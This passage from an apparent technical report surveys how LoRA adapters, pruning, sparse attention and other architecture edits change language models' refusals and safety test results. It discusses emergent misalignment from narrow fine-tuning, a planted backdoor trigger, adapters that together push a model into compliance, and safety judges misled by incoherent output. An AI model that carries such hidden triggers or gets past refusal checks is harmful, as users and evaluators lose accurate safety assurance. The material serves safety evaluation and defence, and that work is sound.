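An adapter can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They trained models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved in toxic ways in conversations unrelated to code, as described in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It didn't appear when the training data contained secure code, or insecure code presented as teaching material.

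Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, showed that small adapters can cause emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice and asked it open-ended questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if a GPT-4o judge gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. With rank-32 adapters on 336 matrices, seven in each of the model's 48 layers, 18.8% of answers were misaligned. With nine rank-1 adapters, 11.25% still were.

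A rank-1 adapter is about the simplest change to a weight matrix, because it can only shift the layer's output along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the input. Of nine such adapters, six seemed to produce general misalignment and two seemed to specialise in medical topics.

Soligo and colleagues also calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations during aligned and misaligned answers, which gave them a "misalignment direction" for each layer. Removing these directions from the nine-adapter model cut the rate of misaligned answers from 11.25% to zero. Removing a direction taken from that model also cut the rate from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model they had trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five attention heads (parallel units within an attention block) that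 contributed most to misalignment were in the same place in every fine-tuned model. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

Later work has narrowed the claim. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o and then trained LoRA adapters for 12 open models. For each model, they compared an adapter trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, so that the ordinary effects of fine-tuning would cancel out. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, were more misaligned with the insecure-code adapter under both random seeds.

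This seems to conflict with the rates that Soligo and colleagues found in a 14-billion-parameter model, but the training data differed, and bad medical advice is closer to openly harmful behaviour than flawed code is. The tests differed too. Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 prompts. Betley and colleagues' GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked for interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on a pre-registered set of 48.

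Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment developed after the models had learned most of the task. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill. A company can do this with little extra work by saving checkpoints during training and testing each one, not just the last.

Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B by training either a single rank-1 adapter or a set of rank-32 adapters on risky financial advice. At first, training on as few as 40 examples of sound advice seemed to cure the model, and further training on bad advice no longer affected it. They then noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared and the model could relapse.

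StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, gave no strong signal of the misalignment because the models' answers to harmful questions had hardly changed. This may be the paper's most useful result for safety testing, since a company that checks a new adapter only for refusals could miss the problem. The company also has to ask the model ordinary questions and read the advice it gives.

### Methods for preserving safety

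The simplest precaution is to mix examples of refusals into the adapter's training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's unsafe response rate after training was 19.7%, compared with 31.8% without them. Adding 1,000 didn't reduce it further (22.1%), and both rates are well above the 5.5% measured before training. Other methods act on the weights instead of the training data.

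Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, corrects an adapter after training. It needs two versions of the base model, one with safety training and one without, and treats the difference between them as a record of what safety training changed:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

Let D be the adapter's change to the same matrix, and P the projection matrix that the method calculates from V. The corrected change is

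D′ = PD if the similarity between D and PD is below a threshold τ, and D′ = D otherwise

In two dimensions, suppose the safety direction is horizontal and the adapter's change is (3, 4). The change's projection onto that direction is (3, 0), and its cosine similarity with the projection is 3/5, or 0.6. Safe LoRA would replace the change with (3, 0) if the threshold τ were 0.7, but would keep (3, 4) if τ were 0.5. The method needs no data or retraining, but Li and colleagues point out that it is sensitive to its settings and can't be used if the developer never released the version without safety training.

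Li and colleagues' own method, SaLoRA, constrains the adapter during training. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies through the original model and record each layer's output. From the strongest r directions in that output, which form the columns of a matrix U, they build a fixed filter:

C = I − UUᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and subtracting UUᵀ removes whatever lies along the recorded directions. The layer adds C(BA − B₀A₀)x to its usual output, where B₀ and A₀ are the adapter's starting values. The adapter can't push the output along those directions, no matter how training changes B and A. The filter makes training harder, so Li and colleagues choose the starting values to suit the task. In their tests, SaLoRA preserved refusals better than other adapter methods and learned the tasks about as well or better.

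Safe LoRA keeps only the part of a weight change that lies along the safety direction, while SaLoRA removes the part that lies along its safety directions. They define these directions differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but researchers haven't settled where in the weights safety is located.

A developer can also merge the fine-tuned model back towards the aligned one by averaging the two sets of weights:

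(1 − λ)W₀ + λ(W₀ + D) = W₀ + λD

A developer can turn down a LoRA adapter's strength by multiplying its weight update by a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the model regains its original refusals but loses the new skill. At values between 0 and 1, the refusals and the skill don't change in proportion to λ, so the developer has to test several values and may not find one that preserves enough of both.

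Someone who downloads a finished adapter usually has neither its training data nor a safe version of it. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues published a repair method for this case in *You Snooze, You Lose* (May 2026). They trained pairs of adapters on the same professional material, one with safety examples mixed in and one without. They then trained a separate network, NeWTral, to convert the weights of the unsafe adapter into those of its safe partner. NeWTral combines a cautious converter with an aggressive one, and a router sets how much of each to apply to each matrix. Once trained for a particular base model, NeWTral can repair another adapter in one pass over its weights.

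NeWTral cut the average unsafe response rate from 70% to 13% across eight professional fields and models with up to 72 billion weights, while keeping 88% of the adapters' specialist knowledge. It also worked on 12 of 14 adapters from a public site. Training adapters with safety examples from the start was more effective than repairing them afterwards, with an average unsafe response rate of 1.4%.

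Arazzi and colleagues attached their adapters to models that had never learned to refuse, so NeWTral was adding refusals rather than restoring ones that an adapter had damaged. Its results may not carry over to a safety-trained base model. The same caution applies to their criticism of methods such as Safe LoRA, which derive one correction from the base model and use it for every adapter. They found that the changes that made a medical adapter and a legal adapter safe pointed in almost unrelated directions. This is a serious objection to using a single correction if the adapter has to add refusals, but a weaker one if it only has to preserve those the base model already has.

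None of these methods replaces testing, but testing can miss unsafe behavior in adapters from unknown sources. Qi and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in a fine-tuned model. The model gave unsafe answers to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% of those with it.

### Safe LoRA under a common test

Developers of safety-preserving methods have usually tested them using different models, harmful requests and judges. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026). They trained ordinary LoRA adapters for four safety-trained models, then tested the adapters with and without Safe LoRA on 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks. They used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to score the answers.

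Four of their training sets had answers that a program could check: school mathematics (GSM8k), science problems with reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and true-or-false reading questions (BoolQ), so for each method they could pick the checkpoint that did best on the task, as a company would. The table gives the unsafe response rates for those checkpoints, with ordinary LoRA before the arrow and Safe LoRA after it.

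| Training data | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8k | 11.2% → 7.2% | 6.9% → 3.2% | 8.5% → 6.9% | 7.0% → 5.9% |
| Science10k | 10.8% → 8.3% | 3.6% → 6.7% | 14.2% → 8.3% | 5.7% → 9.7% |
| ARC | 10.7% → 4.8% | 6.5% → 5.2% | 48.7% → 5.8% | 35.8% → 18.6% |
| BoolQ | 17.1% → 17.1% | 7.8% → 10.0% | 5.2% → 5.2% | 7.1% → 8.2% |

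Safe LoRA lowered the rate in ten of the sixteen cases, raised it in four and made no real difference in two. It reduced task accuracy in eleven cases, most for Llama-1B on Science10k, where it fell from 55% to 47%. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked the safest Safe LoRA checkpoint instead of the most accurate, it was safer than ordinary LoRA in fifteen cases. That comparison favours Safe LoRA, because they still picked the LoRA checkpoint for accuracy.

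The largest improvement, from 48.7% to 5.8%, is probably the least trustworthy. Training on ARC teaches a model to reply with one letter, and some of the Qwen models still did this when given a harmful request. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. An adapter that sorts customer messages into "refund" and "complaint" could cause the same problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking whether the answers are coherent, or rewriting the safety questions in the format the adapter was trained to use.

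On this evidence, Safe LoRA often helps, but a company can't assume it has helped with a particular adapter. The comparison didn't include SaLoRA, merging back or NeWTral, so it isn't evidence for or against the results their developers report.

### Adapters that leave safety unchanged or improve it

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. In five of the sixteen cases in the table, the model with an ordinary LoRA adapter had a lower unsafe response rate than the original. Three of those cases were Qwen-4B. Its original rate was 27.0%, which left plenty of room for improvement, and mathematics training lowered it to 8.5%. For the two larger models, the rate after the last pass was generally close to the original rate.

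Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that safety usually got worse during the first pass or two of training and then recovered, for reasons they couldn't explain. Fraser and colleagues, several of whom worked on both studies, had seen the rate of unsafe responses rise or stay high with more training. The studies used different judges, and the choice of judge can change the result. When Llama-1B was trained on Alpaca, the rate of unsafe responses identified by Llama Guard fell between the first and last passes, while the rate of compliance identified by SORRY-Bench's judge rose overall. The choice of requests can also reverse a result. Llama-8B trained on GSM8k ended up safer than the original on the SORRY-Bench requests but less safe on a set taken from another benchmark, BeaverTails.

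GPT-4o-mini became safer on average when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. The log showed that the service ran a check against OpenAI's usage policies before releasing the model, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added other hidden protections. The result is reassuring for OpenAI's customers, but it is weak evidence about the effects of fine-tuning itself. When the fine-tuned model did comply with a request for hate speech, its answer could be more toxic than anything the original model had produced.

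These results all concern behaviour, but the adapters also changed capability, as their developers intended. Llama-1B's accuracy on Science10k rose from 26% to 55%, although some of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format. An adapter for specialist chemistry or hacking is therefore a reason to repeat the capability evaluations in that field.

### Two adapters together

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever its "refusal score" is above zero, and a certain harmful request scores 3. A customer-service adapter lowers the score by 2, to 1, so the model still refuses. A Spanish adapter, tested separately, has the same effect. With both adapters active, the score is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the model complies. The separate tests were accurate but didn't cover the two adapters together. A 2026 study reportedly found pairs of adapters like this in practice.

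The example assumes that the two adapters' effects add up, and the evidence on that is mixed. Soligo and colleagues' misalignment direction worked across models trained on different subjects, which suggests that separate adapters can push the network the same way. Arazzi and colleagues' safety corrections hardly overlapped from one field to another, which suggests that they don't. But changes that look unrelated in one layer can have similar effects in later layers. Soligo and colleagues compared the direction that a rank-1 adapter had learned with their own misalignment direction and found a cosine similarity of only 0.04. When they added each direction to the model separately, the changes in later layers had a similarity of 0.42. A company therefore can't infer from unrelated-looking weights that two adapters are safe together.

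Separate tests can still give a warning if testers record more than a pass or a fail. If the refusal score is the logarithm of the odds of refusing, the model refuses 95% of the time at a score of 3, 73% at 1 and 27% at −1. A tester who sent each request once and got a refusal would miss the change, but one who sent it 50 times would see refusals fall from about 48 to about 37 with either adapter, and would have good reason to worry about using both. The separate tests can't show how far refusals would fall with both, so the company has to test the two adapters together, at the strengths it plans to serve.

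## How the architecture of a trained model is changed

An adapter leaves a network's layers, attention and experts unchanged. Developers sometimes change these too, usually to make the model cheaper to run. Most of the new network matches the old one, so they usually copy the old weights into the parts they keep rather than start from random weights. They then choose starting values for any new parts and train the result until it works about as well as the original.

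*Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp et al., 2022) measured how much compute is saved by converting an ordinary language model into a mixture of experts instead of training one from scratch. The mixture trained from scratch caught up with the converted one only after using about 120% of the compute that had gone into the original model. With a larger budget, training from scratch may be better. *OLMoE* (2024) decided against conversion, and lists as a large disadvantage that a converted model must keep some of the original's design settings.

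### The usual steps

The developer first edits the structure, for example by deleting layers or exchanging one kind of attention for another, and fills the new network with weights. These changes normally make the model worse, so the developer follows them with recovery training, either on ordinary text or by distillation, in which the new network learns to match the old one's probabilities for every next token. Distillation provides more information per token. If the old model gives "cannot" a probability of 70% and "can" 20%, the new one learns both figures, while a line of text would supply only one of the words.

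After that, the developer should repeat the safety training and test the result. The amount of safety training needed depends on the starting point. Some developers edit a checkpoint from before safety training and then give the new network the full safety training, so it learns to refuse from scratch. Others edit a finished model, which keeps only the refusal behavior that survives the edit and the recovery training. An old refusal score is weak evidence in either case, because the new model either learned its refusals separately or may have lost some of them.

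### Removing layers, heads, neurons and experts

Pruning a model means removing parts of it, such as whole layers. Each layer adds its result to the list of numbers it receives, so the layer after a removed one still gets a list of the right length. Developers can also remove single attention heads, or neurons in the feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). A block that expands 4,096 numbers to 16,384 and back has two matrices with about 134 million weights in total, and removing half of the 16,384 neurons halves the number of weights.

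The hard part is choosing what to remove. Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, pruned experts from gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. To score an expert, they ran text through its layer with and without it and averaged the squared difference:

score of expert i = average of (f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x))²

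Here f is the complete layer and f₋ᵢ is the layer without expert i. They then prepared versions of each layer that kept the best 8, 16, 32, 64, 96 or all 128 experts. Six options for each of the 36 layers give about 10²⁸ possible networks, far too many to try. Their method, Puzzle, changes one layer at a time, measures the damage, and assumes that the damage from several changes is the sum of the damage from each. An optimisation program then finds the combination with the least estimated damage among those that are fast enough.

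The scores depend on the text used to compute them. Bercovich and colleagues found it very important to use text like the model's own answers, and they took their prompts from a dataset meant to improve mathematics, coding, reasoning and instruction following. An expert that mattered mainly for refusing requests about weapons could look unnecessary on such text. They didn't report whether gpt-oss has such an expert.

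The assumption that damage adds up is also doubtful, because changes to a model can interact, just as two adapters can. In *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, a report from the same NVIDIA group, Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by pruning in rounds and recomputing the scores each time. They cut Nemotron-3-Super from 120.7 to 75.3 billion weights. In the first round, they reduced the expert weights to 75% of the original and shrank the memory of the model's Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention. In the second, they reduced the expert weights to 60%, and in the third, they cut the average number of experts that process each token from 22 to 11. After each round, they distilled from the original model, for 24, 43.2 and 52.8 billion tokens respectively.

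A longer distillation followed, and then reinforcement learning on software engineering, because that skill had declined most. Developers direct recovery training at the losses they have measured, so they would train to restore lost refusals only if someone had tested for that loss.

### Substituting cheaper attention

In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The network compares a token's query with the key of every earlier token, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's value it mixes in. The server keeps all the keys and values in memory. Doubling the length of a text doubles this memory and roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

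Developers have several cheaper substitutes:

- Grouped-query attention makes several heads share one set of keys and values. If 64 heads share eight sets, the memory falls to an eighth, and every earlier token stays within reach.
- Window attention compares each token only with the most recent ones, say the last 4,096.
- Sparse attention picks a limited number of earlier tokens according to their content, wherever they are in the text.
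- Linear attention replaces the comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, so its cost grows in proportion to the length of the text.

For *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University compared some of these on an existing model, GLM-9B. They changed half of its layers and tested the resulting models on RULER, a benchmark for long texts. "After training" means after training on another 190 billion tokens.

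| Attention in the changed layers | 4,000 tokens, no training | 128,000 tokens, no training | 128,000 tokens, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention (original model) | 95.19 | 75.28 | – |
| Windows in every other layer | 94.87 | 6.51 | 44.93 |
| Windows in layers chosen by a search | 95.78 | 53.95 | 69.59 |
| Linear (Gated DeltaNet) | – | – | 64.00 |
| Linear, reusing more of the old weights | – | – | 67.03 |

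The choice of layers made a very large difference at 128,000 tokens and almost none at 4,000. The windows were 4,096 tokens long, so the edited network does the same computation as the original on any conversation that fits inside them. Before retraining, a test made up of short harmful questions would therefore give the same results for both models, even though one of them was nearly useless on long documents.

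Some substitutions do little damage even without retraining. *HiSA* (2026) reports switching a very small model, with 135 million weights, to a form of attention that computes only 29% of the usual products. Without any change to the weights, the model's prediction error rose from 2.906 to 2.937. After training on 1.35 billion more tokens, its error was 2.836, against 2.838 for a copy that kept full attention and trained on the same amount. The comparison with this copy is important because extra training improves a model anyway and can hide the harm from an edit. In *AdaSplash-2* (2026), a different substitution clearly worsened a model with a billion weights, though its performance did not collapse, and the researchers then trained it further.

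### Turning one block into several identical experts

A developer can also replace an ordinary feed-forward block with a mixture of experts, which gives the model more weights without a matching increase in the computation for each token. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) explains the arithmetic.

Let FFN(x) be the old block's output for a token. The developer makes several copies of the block, E₁, E₂ and so on, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token and gives each a gate weight p. If the router picks two, the new output is

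y = p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x)

Both experts are copies of the old block, so both return FFN(x), and y = (p₁ + p₂)FFN(x). If the gate weights sum to one, y is exactly FFN(x). For example, if the old block returned (2, −1) and the gate weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the experts contribute (1.4, −0.7) and (0.6, −0.3), which add up to (2, −1). The output is the same whichever experts the router picks, so the router's weights can start at random.

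With eight copies, the layer has eight times as many feed-forward weights as before, plus a new router. Yet apart from rounding, the model answers every request as it did before, so every safety result for the old model still holds. Conversely, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca, its refusals weakened although its architecture stayed the same. A change in architecture is therefore a poor indicator of a change in behaviour.

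The equality depends on when the router applies softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. If the router applies softmax to all eight experts and then keeps the top two, an untrained router gives each expert about an eighth, so the two gate weights sum to about a quarter and the output shrinks from (2, −1) to about (0.5, −0.25). If it picks the two first and applies softmax only to them, the weights sum to one and the equality holds. He and colleagues got better final models by applying softmax first, even though this breaks the equality, and compensated by enlarging the experts' weights.

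Using smaller experts requires two adjustments. Suppose the developer cuts the block into eight slices, copies each slice eight times to make 64 experts, and has the router pick eight. To reproduce the old output, the router has to pick one copy of every slice, which a random router probably wouldn't do. He and colleagues gave corresponding copies of all eight slices the same starting scores, so the router picks a complete set. Each expert's output is then multiplied by a gate weight of about 1/64. To compensate, they multiplied the weights in both of an expert's matrices by four. The function between the matrices squares its input, so the output grows by a factor of 4² × 4 = 64 and returns to about its old size. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes this procedure in NVIDIA's training software, and *Marco-MoE* (2026) uses a similar correction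 for its multilingual models.

Further training then makes the experts differ, because the router sends them different tokens and gives them different gate weights, so each copy receives different corrections. If E₁(x) becomes (2.4, −1) and E₂(x) becomes (1, 1), the same gate weights now produce (1.98, −0.4). He and colleagues compared the experts' weights with those of the original block. When they trained with small steps, the cosine similarity stayed close to 1. With steps as large as those in the original training, it fell to between 0.6 and 0.7, and the model performed better. In their largest experiment, a converted 15-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.3% for the unconverted model after the same training. To get that improvement, a developer has to let the experts diverge, and the model is then no longer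 guaranteed to behave as it did before.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) deliberately separated the experts in *UpSafe°C* to strengthen refusals. They converted only the layers whose activations best distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. There, they kept the original block unchanged and trained the copies on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. They then froze all the experts and used those requests and 915 harmless ones to train the router to send harmful prompts to the copies. An operator can use a setting between 0 and 1 to shift the routing towards or away from these safety experts, so a refusal score for this model is incomplete without the setting's value.

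### Adding layers, images and longer context

A new layer has no effect at first if its last matrix holds only zeros, because it adds nothing to the list of numbers passing through. A new LoRA adapter likewise does nothing while B is zero. Developers can also add layers by copying existing ones. Komatsuzaki and colleagues did this with a small language model, and the enlarged model soon outperformed the original, but by less than a model they had converted to experts using similar compute.

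To let a language model take in images, developers usually attach an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into a series of vectors. A small connecting network converts these to the same length as the language model's token vectors, and the language model processes them along with the text. Requests without images get the same answers as before if the developer trains only the connecting network, but those answers can change if the language model is trained as well. Either way, users can now put a harmful request in a picture, which no earlier test of the model could have covered.

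Extending a model's context requires changing how the network represents position. Many models use rotary embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle mθ, where m is the token's position and θ is fixed for each pair. When the network compares tokens at positions m and n, the result depends on (m − n)θ, and therefore on the distance between them. If a model was trained on texts of 4,000 tokens, its training did not include the angles for a distance of 100,000.

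Dividing the angles by 32 fits a text of 128,000 tokens into the range the model was trained on. A common method, YaRN, applies the full division only to the pairs that rotate slowly, because the model uses the fast ones to keep track of nearby words. Developers normally train the model on long texts as well. Zhipu, for example, extended GLM-5's context from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens in stages. The scaling factor is one number in a configuration file, so an operator can adjust it without changing the weights.

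### DeepSeek's move from V3.1-Terminus to V3.2-Exp

On 29 September 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which adds sparse attention to its V3.1-Terminus model. This is the only architectural change, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (2025). V3.2-Exp has 671 billion weights and accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

DeepSeek added a small component called an indexer to the model's attention. For the token at position t, it gives every earlier token s a score:

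I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ)

The qⱼ are small queries computed from token t, kₛ is a small key computed from token s, and the wⱼ are weights that depend on token t. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. For a token at position 100,000, that is about 2% of the text before it. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but this takes much less computation than full attention.

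DeepSeek started from a checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus that had been through general training but not post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. The company trained this checkpoint in two stages, then repeated the post-training.

| Stage | Weights that changed | Attention | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The indexer's only | Full | 2.1 billion |
| Sparse training | All | Sparse | 943.7 billion |
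| Post-training | All | Sparse | Not stated |

During the warm-up, the indexer learned to predict which tokens the existing attention weighted most heavily. The model didn't yet use these predictions, so adding the indexer changed its structure without changing its output. In the second stage, DeepSeek's model began to read only the tokens the indexer selected, and training adjusted all its weights to this. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes how MiniMax, another Chinese company, also warms up an indexer before switching a trained model to sparse attention.

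For post-training, DeepSeek kept the pipeline, algorithm and data from V3.1-Terminus, so that any difference would come from the new attention mechanism. It trained specialist models in five fields, such as mathematics and coding, and used them to produce training data. It then ran one stage of reinforcement learning that combined reasoning, tool use and what the report calls human alignment.

V3.2-Exp scored higher than V3.1-Terminus on seven of the 14 benchmarks DeepSeek published, lower on six and the same on one. These include the largest differences:

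| Benchmark | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot (coding) | 76.1 | 74.5 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2046 | 2121 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 38.5 | 40.1 |
| BrowseComp-zh (web search in Chinese) | 45.0 | 47.9 |

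DeepSeek attributes the lower scores on Humanity's Last Exam, HMMT and a science benchmark to shorter reasoning, and reports that the gap closed in intermediate checkpoints that reasoned at similar length. This is reassuring about capability, but it also means that the same post-training recipe produced a model that behaves somewhat differently.

Although DeepSeek took care over post-training, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of sparse attention, because V3.2-Exp also had nearly 946 billion tokens of extra general training. DeepSeek did not report a full-attention copy trained on the same tokens, which is the kind of control *HiSA* used. A gain from the extra training could have partly offset a loss from sparse attention.

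DeepSeek published no safety results for the change, though it may have run safety tests privately. Its report has no figures for refusals, jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities, and its model card lists the same 14 benchmarks as the report. A later paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), reports that users in blind comparisons on Chatbot Arena rated V3.2-Exp and its predecessor about equally, and that V3.2-Exp did well in independent tests on long texts. These findings are little evidence of whether V3.2-Exp refuses harmful requests as often as its predecessor.

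V3.2-Exp went live in the app, on the website and in the API on the day it was announced, and the API model names stayed the same. DeepSeek kept V3.1-Terminus available through a temporary API until 15 October so that customers could compare the two models. Customers who relied on safety tests of the old model had 16 days to run them on both.

### Two cases from 2026

Zhipu used DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5, released in February 2026. It made the change before post-training and used 20 billion tokens for the sparse stage, about a fiftieth of what DeepSeek used. The indexer can reach any earlier token, and *GLM-5* calls the method "lossless by construction" for that reason. This claim is too strong, because the model still ignores the tokens that the indexer leaves out. In Zhipu's own tests, the sparse version of GLM-5 gained six points on one long-text benchmark and lost three on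 another. A smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, fell from 79.21 to 71.35 on RULER at 128,000 tokens when Zhipu had trained only the indexer. After full training, it scored 0.35 points below the original.

NVIDIA's work on gpt-oss-120B is closer to what a company might do with a model it has downloaded, because OpenAI had already finished the model and trained it to refuse harmful requests. Bercovich and colleagues removed a quarter of the model's experts and limited 8 of its 18 full-attention layers to a window of 8,192 tokens. They also raised the YaRN scaling factor from 32 to 56. The resulting model, gpt-oss-puzzle-88B, has about 73% of the original's weights.

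They then distilled it on 84 billion tokens of the original model's answers and trained it with reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The experts and routers stayed frozen throughout. On eight H100 chips, the new model produced 1.63 times as many tokens per second as the original with long texts and 1.22 times as many with short ones. At the highest reasoning setting, its average accuracy was 58.67%, against 58.19% for the original, with both models storing their keys and values at eight bits. Some individual scores changed more, rising from 45.82 to 56.02 on one long-text benchmark and falling from 46.75 to 40.75 on another.

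The eight benchmarks in this comparison cover knowledge, science, mathematics, coding, instruction following and long texts, but none measures refusals. The distillation would have helped preserve refusals only to the extent that the original model's answers contained them.

The same project shows again how much weights can matter, because four versions of its pruned model have the same architecture but wrote answers of very different lengths. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote 15,630 tokens per answer at the highest setting. Training on hard reasoning alone raised this to 21,560, and training on a mixture of reasoning levels lowered it to 9,960. Bercovich and colleagues averaged the weights of these last two versions and released the result, which wrote 14,280.

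### Why the result is usually a new model file

An operator can use a different adapter for each request because all the adapters share the same base. Two models with different architectures can't share a base like this, and after nearly a trillion tokens of training, V3.2-Exp probably had few weights identical to those of V3.1-Terminus. A server that runs both models therefore needs a complete second set of weights. At eight bits per weight, 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*, a guide to serving the model, recommends eight H200 chips, which together have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, enough for one set of weights but not two.

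The new structure also needs new software. vLLM requires an extra library to compute the indexer's scores and supports the model only on certain NVIDIA data-centre chips. LMSYS's *SGLang Day 0 Support for DeepSeek-V3.2 with Sparse Attention* (2025) announced support in SGLang, another serving program, on the day of release and told users to download a new version of the server. A changed architecture therefore normally arrives as a separate file with its own snapshot identifier, so testers can at least name it precisely.

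But an operator can narrow an attention window or change a position-scaling factor in the configuration and keep the same weights file. Software mistakes can also alter the computation. In November 2025, DeepSeek announced that its demonstration code for V3.2-Exp had arranged the indexer's numbers in the wrong order when encoding positions, which could have made the model perform worse. Anyone who had tested the model with that code had run the wrong computation, even though the weights were correct. To identify what they tested, evaluators need to record the configuration and the version of the serving software as well as a hash of the weights.

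## How architecture changes affect safety results and the tests themselves

DeepSeek's published results for V3.2-Exp and NVIDIA's for gpt-oss-puzzle-88B don't include refusal rates. Most of what researchers know about how changes like these affect refusals comes from experiments on smaller open-weight models. In several, the model answered far more harmful requests while its general ability barely changed. In others, ability and refusals both collapsed, or the model refused more than before.

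### Removing layers and weights

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They took two of the 16 layers from Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, four of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B and seven of 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B, then tested each model before retraining it. The share of 100 unsafe prompts that the models refused fell from 66–97% to 29–51%.

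They also lost much of their ability. They kept at most 5% of their original score on function calling, in which a model writes a correctly formatted request to a tool, and at most 7% on mathematics. Some of the answers that replaced refusals were therefore probably useless, but Dhoka and colleagues only searched for refusal phrases and didn't check whether the other answers were harmful.

How many refusals came back depended on the retraining data. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. After retraining on an even mixture that included safety examples, it still refused more than half of the harmless prompts. An automated planner then chose a mixture with no safety examples, and the model retrained on it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. A common summary score averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless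 prompts answered. It is (97 + 49)/2 = 73 for the original model and (50 + 94)/2 = 72 for the model retrained on the planner's mixture. A company that looked only at this score would conclude that little had changed, although the model now refused about half as many unsafe prompts.

Safety scores can also mislead when compression damages a model's ability to write. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compressed Llama-2 and Tülu-2, a fine-tuned version of it, by pruning (setting 10% to 60% of the individual weights to zero) or quantisation (lowering precision). With the simplest form of pruning, toxicity scores fell almost to zero because the models had stopped writing recognisable English, which the classifiers rated as harmless. Bias on multiple-choice questions mostly stayed the same or rose. Quantisation largely preserved both toxicity and bias. Xu and colleagues didn't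 measure refusals, so their results don't show whether quantisation preserves those too.

Pruning can weaken refusals by removing the small part of the network they depend on. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes earlier work in which disabling a few thousand neurons removed most refusals with little effect on general ability. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) locates refusal mainly in the feed-forward blocks and the middle of the network.

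If that explanation is right, protecting the parts that produce refusals should help, and some evidence suggests it does. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) compares an existing pruning method with a version designed to preserve the circuits behind refusals. When both were applied to Llama-2-7B-Chat at a pruning ratio of 0.3, the model pruned with the existing method accepted 35.3% of the prompts it should have refused, compared with 21.6% for the protective version. Since the ratio was the same, the difference came from what each method removed.

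Pruning can also make a model refuse more. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) collected safe and unsafe answers from Mistral-7B and looked for weights that contributed much more to the unsafe ones. They removed about 3% of the model's weights, in rounds and without retraining. The unsafe response rate on the HarmBench requests fell from 22.8% to 1.17%. But the model also refused 46% of harmless requests, up from 22.7%, and its general helpfulness score fell from 8.07 to 7.13. When they instead removed 3% of the weights in a single pass, spread evenly over the network, the unsafe response rate was 11.2% and the helpfulness score was 2.70.

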